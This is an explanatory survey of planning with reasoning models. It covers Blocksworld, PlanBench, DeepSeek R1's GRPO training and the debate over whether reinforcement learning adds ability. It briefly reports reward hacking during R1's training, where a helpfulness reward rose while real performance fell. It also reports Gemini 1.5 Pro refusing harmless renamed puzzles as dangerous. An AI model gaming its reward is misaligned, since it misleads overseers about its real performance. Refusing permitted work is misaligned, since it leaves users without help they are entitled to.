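# Multi-step planning in reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o-series and their successors

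## Planning problems and reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were the first well-known ones, and all the leading laboratories have since built their own. In artificial intelligence research, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from a known situation to a goal. It is an old research subject, with its own notation, competitions and search programs. It is also a good test of reasoning models, because a program can check a proposed plan step by step without relying on human judgment.

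### States, actions and goals

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, uses the textbook definition of a planning problem. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and it usually leaves many other facts unspecified.

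In symbols, an action *a* is possible in state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*. Taking it removes the facts it makes false, del(*a*), and then adds the facts it makes true, add(*a*), so the new state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal *G*. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action is possible when it is taken and every fact in *G* holds at the end.

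This is classical planning, which assumes that every action has one certain outcome, the planner can see everything, and nothing changes unless the planner changes it. Helmert and Röger (2025) call it the "easy case" in *Planning and Optimization*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, but show that it is still hard.

### A worked example

The most common example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit that it has little direct practical significance, but they studied it for years because they thought a clear artificial problem lets researchers prove theorems and run systematic experiments on why planning is hard.

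PlanBench's version has four actions. The hand can *pick up* a block from the table or *unstack* it from another block if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. The hand can *put down* the block it holds on the table, or *stack* it on another block if that block is clear.

Suppose that C stands on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

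| Step | Action | Why it is possible | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear, the hand is empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, the hand is empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B on C, A on the table |
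| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, the hand is empty | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down. A must end up on B, B must end up on C, and C has to come off A before A can move.

The obvious approach, achieving the two parts of the goal one at a time, takes ten actions in either order because the solver has to undo the part it finished first. If it starts with "A on B", the hand unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B, which takes four actions. B now has to go onto C, but A is on top of it, so the hand has to take A off again. The remaining work, including removing A, takes six actions. If the solver starts with "B on C", the hand stacks B on C in two actions, but C is still on A,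 so the solver has to dismantle a tower of three to reach A.

So the two halves of the goal cannot be solved separately and then joined. The good plan begins with an action that achieves neither half, moving C to the table, and then achieves the halves in the only order that works. Planning programs of the early 1970s often treated each part of a goal separately, and they handled this problem badly. It became known as Sussman's anomaly, although Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit Allen Brown with proposing it and Gerald Sussman with popularizing it. They count a whole move, from lifting a block to setting it down, as a single action, so their plan for the problem has three steps. Plan lengths from different studies are comparable only if the studies count actions in the same way.

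Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. Each problem has a domain file, which defines the kinds of fact and the available actions, and a task file, which specifies the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

### Any plan, or a shortest one

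Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: six with all the blocks in one tower, six with a tower of two and a block by itself, and one with each block directly on the table. *B1. Transition Systems and Propositional Logic* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) lists 501 arrangements for five blocks and 58,941,091 for ten. These figures exclude states in which the hand is holding a block.

There are *n*! ways to line up *n* blocks, and each line can be cut into *k* towers at any *k* − 1 of its *n* − 1 gaps. Dividing the number of resulting arrangements by *k*! gives the number of distinct states with *k* towers, since it does not matter where on the table each tower stands. Adding up the results for every *k* from 1 to *n* gives the total number of states, which for five blocks is 120 + 240 + 120 + 20 + 1 = 501. Blocksworld is small by the standards of the field. Some common benchmark problems have more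 than 10²⁰⁰ reachable states, too many for a planner to list.

But a problem can have many states and still be easy. When any valid plan will do, Blocksworld is easy for a solver that knows to start by moving every block to the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This method always works, needs at most two moves per block, and takes time proportional to the number of blocks.

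Finding a *shortest* plan, however, is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau proved, which means that no known method stays fast on every large case. More surprisingly, they found that the difficulty doesn't come from conflicts like the one in Sussman's anomaly, where achieving one goal undoes another. A simple rule handles those conflicts: if a block can go straight to its final place, move it there; otherwise, find a block that belongs on the table and put it there. On Sussman's anomaly, this rule produces the shortest plan at once.

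Deadlocks make it hard to find the shortest plan. Suppose block *a* is above *c* and block *d* is above *e*, and the goal is to have *a* above *e* and *d* above *c*. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them has to make an extra trip to the table. Which one hardly matters when there is a single deadlock, but when many overlap, moving a well-chosen block can break several at once. The hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all. Choosing arbitrarily still gives a plan at most twice as long as the shortest.

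"NP-hard" describes the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program that finds shortest Blocksworld plans and works "pretty well" with up to about 150 blocks. Most planning domains, however, have no recipe like the one for Blocksworld. For classical planning in general, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still.

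When a model produces valid Blocksworld plans in a test, we cannot tell from their validity whether it searched for them or applied the recipe.

### What does not count as planning

Scheduling is the problem most closely related to planning. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, written by Smith, Frank and Jónsson at NASA in 2000, uses the example of a spacecraft that has more observations to make than it has time for. Deciding when to do each task on a given list, and with which instrument, is scheduling. In planning, the solver has to work out what the tasks are. Photographing an asteroid requires a calibrated camera, calibration requires turning towards a calibration target, and the turn uses fuel. The solver usually doesn't know in advance how many actions the goal will take.

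Real missions involve both planning and scheduling, which blurs the line between them, and benchmark names blur it further. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, an early evaluation of o1, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) argue that several popular tests named for planning actually measure scheduling. Examples include TravelPlanner, which asks for an itinerary of three to seven days, and Natural Plan, which deals with trips, calendars and meetings. A good score on one of these is weak evidence that a model can solve planning problems like Sussman's anomaly.

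Execution is also separate from planning. It means carrying out steps already decided on. Once the six actions above are chosen, moving the blocks is execution, and so is working through the list on paper while tracking each block's position. A solver can choose the right steps and then lose its place, or carry out a bad plan without error. *Automated Planning and Acting*, a textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, is about how deciding and doing interact.

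A proposed plan can sound sensible but be impossible to carry out. In the example, "Put B on C, then put A on B" mentions the right blocks in the right order, but it fails at the third action because the hand cannot pick up A while C is on it. Language models are trained on many plans for trips, meals and projects, and can produce something similar on request. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues built PlanBench because, they argued, it is hard to tell on everyday tasks whether a model is planning or retrieving something from its training data. PlanBench therefore uses exact rules and a verifier, a program that applies a plan's actions one at a time from the starting state and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or the goal is not true at the end. The usual verifier for PDDL is VAL.

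### Soundness and completeness

A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property implies the other. For example, a program that never returns a plan is sound but not complete.

Classical planners, the field's conventional search programs, can offer both guarantees, and a complete planner can also confirm that a problem has no solution. The completeness guarantee assumes unlimited time and memory, though. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three strong planners half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and all three left some problems unsolved.

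Language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. Corrêa and colleagues run every plan a model writes through the verifier VAL and discard the ones that fail, which makes the combination of model and verifier sound. Completeness is harder to achieve, because a verifier cannot supply a valid plan that the model failed to write. A model's statement that no plan exists is also not proof, whereas the same report from a complete planner is.

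### From chat models to reasoning models

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are the units of text the model reads and writes. A short, common word is often a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. To produce an answer, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is finished. An ordinary chat model is a language model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

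A reasoning model also writes one token after another, but it is trained to write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its answer. The trace may run to many thousands of tokens. On the blocks problem, a chat model that goes straight to its answer and opens with "pick up B" has already put a bad first step into the plan. A reasoning model can write the same step in its trace, detect a few lines later that A is now buried, start again with C, and give the user only the final plan.

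Chat models can also think step by step when a user asks them to, but Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues describe such prompting as brittle, with gains that do not reliably last as problems get bigger. Reasoning models write at length without being asked, and write more when the problem is harder.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Producing a token takes roughly the same computation whether the question is easy or hard, so the main way to use more on a hard question is to generate more tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues timed o1-preview on 600 small Blocksworld problems, and it took about 40 seconds on average. When they replaced all the meaningful names with random strings and stated the same problems in PDDL, the model took about 111 seconds. Fast Downward, a classical planner, took 0.12 seconds in both cases.

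OpenAI kept o1's reasoning traces private, so outside researchers in 2024 could only guess at what the model was doing before it answered. DeepSeek published R1 and let users read its traces, which is why much of the detailed research on reasoning traces uses R1.

### The line of models

The models have changed so quickly that a test result is hard to interpret without the model's name and date. The name "o1" alone is ambiguous, because the early results are for o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini, and the full o1 came out about three months later.

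| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Research on planning lags behind these releases. The newest model in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a large share of the published experiments still concern o1-preview and R1, which are about two years old.

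## How reinforcement learning produces step-by-step reasoning

Most public knowledge of how reasoning models learn their habits comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues described R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, and published a revised version with a long supplement in *Nature* later that year. Some scores changed between the two versions.

DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, from DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model is a language model before reinforcement learning for reasoning. This one has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. R1-Zero was an experiment in using reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples of good reasoning. R1, the finished product, went through several more training stages.

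### Questions, answers and rewards

At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to every question in a small batch. The answers differed because the model picks each token partly at random. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. The template did not tell the model to check its work or try several methods, because the team wanted to see what the training would produce without such advice.

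A program then scored every answer by fixed rules. For a mathematics question, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it ran the model's code on test cases. A second, smaller rule rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning between the markers. Neither rule measured the quality of the reasoning, so a trace full of errors received the full accuracy reward if the final answer was right.

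The usual alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that grades answers. Guo and colleagues avoided one for R1-Zero because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the grader. They later used reward models to train R1 for general helpfulness, and the *Nature* version shows an example of reward hacking in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

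According to the *Nature* version, the reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The logic problems included ciphers, brain teasers and number puzzles. The description mentions no planning problems like Blocksworld, although a verifier could have scored those just as automatically. Any ability R1 has on planning problems therefore probably carried over from other subjects or from its base model.

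### The GRPO update

The scores have to change the model somehow, and DeepSeek's method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the answers in a group receive rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two answers in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

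More generally, with *m* right answers out of *G*, a right answer gets √((*G* − *m*)/*m*) and a wrong one −√(*m*/(*G* − *m*)), as Cai, Fang and colleagues show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). For groups of eight this gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
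| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure.

The update then changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Let *ρ*ᵢ be the probability of answer *i* under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

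min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ) − *β* · *D*.

The "clip" function holds *ρ*ᵢ between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, which removes the incentive to change the model very much in response to a single batch. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The team replaced the reference copy with the current model from time to time, so that the model could still change a lot over a long training run.

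The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if the model takes a wrong approach and then corrects it, the error and the correction get the same credit as the rest of the trace. Self-correction can therefore become more common without being rewarded directly, as long as answers that contain it are right more often than answers that don't.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this works poorly for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. PPO also penalizes the model at every token for drifting from the reference model, which may discourage long answers. In their comparison on a smaller model, PPO nearly matched GRPO, but only after careful tuning.

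GRPO can't learn from a question if all eight answers are wrong, as in the first row of the table. Every reward equals the mean of 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as 0. Only the penalty for drifting still affects the model. The same happens when all eight answers are right, but then there is less to learn.

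The model learns from a question only when its group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. If the model has a chance *p* of solving the question in one try and the tries are independent, a group of *G* answers is mixed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^G − *p*^G. For a group of 16, this happens nearly always when *p* is 50%, about 15% of the time when *p* is 1%, and 1.6% of the time when *p* is 0.1%. A problem that the base model never solves provides no signal for this kind of training.

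### Longer traces and second thoughts

DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve some hard problems. The team tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. In the January version, R1-Zero's average score rises from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The *Nature* version gives the final score as 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, R1-Zero scored 86.7% in both versions. The January version lists OpenAI's o1 of September 2024 at 74.4% on single answers and 83.3% when the most common answer was used. But on the contest site Codeforces, R1-Zero's rating of 1444 was far below o1's 1843.

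Most of the gain came on hard problems. The *Nature* version reports results on MATH, a set of competition questions graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 climbed from about 55% to 90%.

Over the same period, the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not rewarded. They also began to include rechecking and changes of approach. Guo and colleagues counted ten words they took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The overall count is weak evidence of reflection by itself, because longer traces contain more of most words, but the late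 rise of "wait" is harder to explain by length.

The best-known example is the "aha moment" described in the January version. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*. It squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and said it would reevaluate the problem step by step. It then squared both sides again, as before. The published excerpt shows the model going back over its work but not coming up with a new idea.

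Such behaviour does not have to come from reinforcement learning either. According to the *Nature* version, the base model's training text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make a model that people would want to use, Guo and colleagues went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

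DeepSeek began training R1 with a "cold start", fine-tuning the model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning. To make these, it collected R1-Zero's reasoning traces, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had human annotators and another model rewrite them in a conversational first person. It then used reinforcement learning similar to R1-Zero's, adding a reward for staying in one language. In a separate test on a small model, that reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced programming ability.

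For the third stage, they sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the right ones, which gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. A final round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The *Nature* version gives scores after each stage:

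| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 46.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 71.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 72.0 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 83.3 |

The cold start left the model almost 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and the next stage recovered 15 of those points. The added stages improved programming and instruction following the most. IF-Eval measures instruction following by testing whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. The finished R1 still scores below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap is larger on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, where R1 scores 78.8% and R1-Zero scores 88.1%.

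Results from an outside test also suggest that the examples of good reasoning contributed little to reasoning ability. On ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, ARC Prize measured 14% for R1-Zero and 15% for R1.

The examples did change how the reasoning sounds. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid style mainly reflects choices DeepSeek made. R1's tone is not evidence that its reasoning trace reflects the computation behind the answer.

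R1's scores were close to those of the full version of o1, released in December 2024. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, while their Codeforces ratings were 2029 and 2061. On GPQA Diamond, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000 in rented computing, not including the base model.

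Guo and colleagues also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller models, a technique called distillation. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME. In the January version, they report that distillation worked better on a model of this size than applying reinforcement learning directly.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI had reported the general pattern four months before DeepSeek. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its announcement of o1, attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and reports that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute. In the first reported results, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces problems, placed among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, and was more accurate than people with PhDs on GPQA.

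OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025) reports that, for o3, a further tenfold increase, approximately, in both training compute and reasoning at answer time still produced clear gains. However, ARC Prize found that o1's and o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 grew with the logarithm of the compute used to answer, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that compute by the same factor.

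OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to run code and use other tools while reasoning. Buntz (2025) reported in *R&D World* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned at the launch a case in which o3 made 600 tool calls in a row. Tool calls let o3 add new information to its reasoning trace as it works, which R1 could not do.

OpenAI kept most of the rest private. TechTalks' *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's new reasoning models* (2025) found no details about architecture or training data, except that reinforcement learning played an important part. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes the training in similarly general terms. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether o1's rewards depended only on final answers, as R1-Zero's did, or how much human-written reasoning went into the training. Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a model therefore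 use open models, most of them much smaller.

### New ability or better reliability

R1-Zero's AIME score may have risen because training enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it made the model reliable on problems it previously solved only occasionally. An average score cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers give each model many tries at each problem.

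The measure here is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 5% per try, 64 tries give a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

The ranking of two models by pass@*k* can reverse as *k* increases. If a trained model always solves 70 of 100 problems and never solves the other 30, it scores 70% for every *k*. A base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem scores 5% with one try and about 96% with 64.

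Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something much like this in real models. They compared open models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

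The trained models had more problems they nearly always solved, but also more they never solved. This fits how the update works, since it shifts probability towards the sampled answers that succeeded, and a rare solution that isn't sampled can become less likely.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was new. Given enough tries, the base model solved almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. The trained model's answers also had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model gave them high probability and could easily have written them itself. The perplexity test covered only two problems, however, so it is weak evidence.

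By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its traces beat its base model at every *k*, which suggests that a stronger model can teach a student model solutions it would not find by itself.

DeepSeek's own account now puts more emphasis on what the base model could already do. The January version of the R1 paper presents R1-Zero as a model that "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". The *Nature* version concludes that the base model already has substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation unlock it.

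Still, the claim that "the base model can already do it" is imprecise unless it specifies the number of tries. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough tries even random typing would produce a right answer, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They show that the base model succeeds within a number of tries that a laboratory can practically run. Their main experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually make a trained model surpass its base.

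### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@*k* as a measure because it counts any correct final answer, including one that a model reaches by faulty reasoning or luck. This matters on AIME because each problem has only a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

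A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, counts a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Checking thousands of traces by hand is impractical, so the researchers who proposed it used another language model as the judge and confirmed its reliability on a sample. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model for every number of tries up to 1,024.

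Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability *α*, incorrect reasoning does so with a lower probability *β*, and a fraction *p* of the model's traces contain correct reasoning. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation *σ*, the average advantage is (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ* for correct reasoning and −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ* for incorrect reasoning. With *α* = 0.9, *β* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, the averages are about +1.46 and −0.36, so GRPO reinforces correct reasoning on average.

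The derivation is convincing as far as it goes, but Yue and colleagues could accept all of it, because it describes correct reasoning becoming more common when some is already there. If *p* is zero, there is nothing to reinforce. Only the measured curves are evidence against their claim, and those depend on the judge, a small model distilled from a later version of R1. It may grade traces that resemble R1's more leniently than the untidy output of a base model.

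Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some traces themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for five of the six they could judge. On a set of easier school problems, they found one for 24 out of 25. These samples are small, but they make it hard to attribute the base models' successes to luck alone.

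Programming provides clearer evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed in programming as they had in mathematics, but Wen and colleagues point to another team's result on a newer programming benchmark, where the trained model kept its lead.

### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

If a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, one remedy is to make those problems solvable first. Cai and colleagues built a curriculum to do this. They gave a student model 256 tries at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many tries the first success took. A teacher model then wrote full solutions to a few dozen problems, some that the student had first solved after slightly more than 32 tries and some that it had failed to solve in 256. The researchers fine-tuned the student on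 these solutions, ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of AIME and 500 questions from MATH. Compared with the starting models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The curriculum versions solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 tries, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

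Of the three results, this one most strongly supports the view that training can extend what a model solves, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add new solutions. Cai and colleagues compare the starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full curriculum, but they don't test a model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

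Some of the numbers are also odd. One of the starting models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's successor, scores 0% on AIME 2024 with one try, while DeepSeek reported 55.5% on the same test for an older and smaller distilled model. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, seems to have lowered the scores, and part of the gain may come from learning to work within that set-up. The paper also gives two different one-try scores for the same curriculum-trained model on the MATH questions, 46.1% and 63.9%.

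Even without these problems, 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve something. Cai and colleagues themselves calculate that this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2% per try. A problem that moves from "unsolved" to "solved" may have gone from a very small chance of success to a slightly larger one. At such low rates, new ability and better reliability differ only in degree, and the cutoff between them depends on the number of tries.

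Generating many candidate answers is especially useful in planning, because a verifier can test 256 proposed plans and keep one that works, while a student with 256 different answers to a mathematics problem still has to work out which is right. A base model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is therefore already useful for planning, if slow, and reinforcement learning mainly saves computation. Lucky guesses are also less of a concern, because the verifier checks every action in the plan. But all three studies used mathematics, programming or visual problems, and none of them ran this comparison on planning. The large improvement on planning problems from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a chat model, to GPT-5 is no substitute for that comparison, because the two models may differ in much more than their reinforcement learning.

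## Whether the models produce valid plans

A group at Arizona State University created PlanBench and spent two years using it to argue that language models cannot plan. The group published results for o1 within about a week of the model's release. Results from 2025 and 2026 contradict part of the group's argument.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model does "approximate retrieval", putting together text that resembles the plans in its training data. They grant that models know a great deal about planning, such as what a wedding usually involves, but argue that models can't assemble that knowledge into a sequence of actions that don't interfere with each other. In their tests, only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote were valid on average.

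Low scores alone would only show that models plan badly. The stronger claim rests on what happens when researchers rename the parts of a problem, which they call obfuscation. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A planner works from the structure of a problem, meaning which actions are possible in which states and what each action changes.
2. Renaming the actions, objects and facts leaves the structure unchanged.
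3. Language models solve many problems with ordinary names but almost none after the renaming.
4. So language models do not plan.

Renaming preserves a planning problem's structure by definition. Suppose *f* replaces every name with a new one and never gives two things the same name. Then the preconditions satisfy pre(*f*(*a*)) = *f*(pre(*a*)) for every action *a*, and the same holds for the facts the action adds and deletes. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is therefore valid for the original problem exactly when *f*(*a*₁), …, *f*(*a*ₙ) is valid for the renamed one. The two problems have the same number of states and their shortest plans are the same length, and a classical planner does equally well on both.

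PlanBench includes a renamed version of Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, with this vocabulary:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Unstack A from B | Feast A from B |
| Put down A | Succumb A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |
| A is clear | Province A |
| A is on the table | Planet A |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds A | Pain A |
| A is on B | A craves B |

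In this vocabulary, Sussman's anomaly starts with C craving A. Planet A, planet B, province B, province C and harmony are also true. The goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C. The shortest plan is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, and overcome A from B. Each action is possible for the same reason as before. "Attack A", for instance, would fail as the first move because province A becomes true only after "feast C from A". A patient reader can check the plan against the rules, but will probably find it much harder to come up with than when the objects were blocks.

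Chat models almost always failed on the Mystery version. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), where "LRMs" means large reasoning models, reports results for ten chat models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with ordinary names and 0.8% in the Mystery version. Claude 3 Opus went from 59.3% to zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

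The weakest step is the claim about planners. People can plan, but they also rely on familiar names. Someone who solves the block puzzle in a few seconds might give up on the version with cravings and feasts, and nobody would conclude that this person cannot plan. A failure after renaming could come from trouble keeping track of strange words. But unfamiliar words were not the whole problem for GPT-4. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the complete key, telling it to think of "attack" as picking up a block and so on, it still solved only 10% of the puzzles.

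Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a model that answers yes or no straight away can't be working the answer out, because it does the same amount of computation for every question, while some questions in logic take an unlimited amount of work to settle. This is a fair point about such models, but it hardly applies to a model that writes a longer trace for a harder problem. The group acknowledged the difference seven months later, when they described o1 as an "approximate reasoner" and earlier models as approximate retrievers.

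### What o1-preview could do

The first results for o1-preview and o1-mini, which Valmeekam and colleagues extended in October 2024, look like this:

| Test | Problems | o1-preview (%) | o1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8 | 56.6 |
| The same, Mystery names | 600 | 52.8 | 19.1 |
| The same, random strings as names | 600 | 37.3 | 3.5 |
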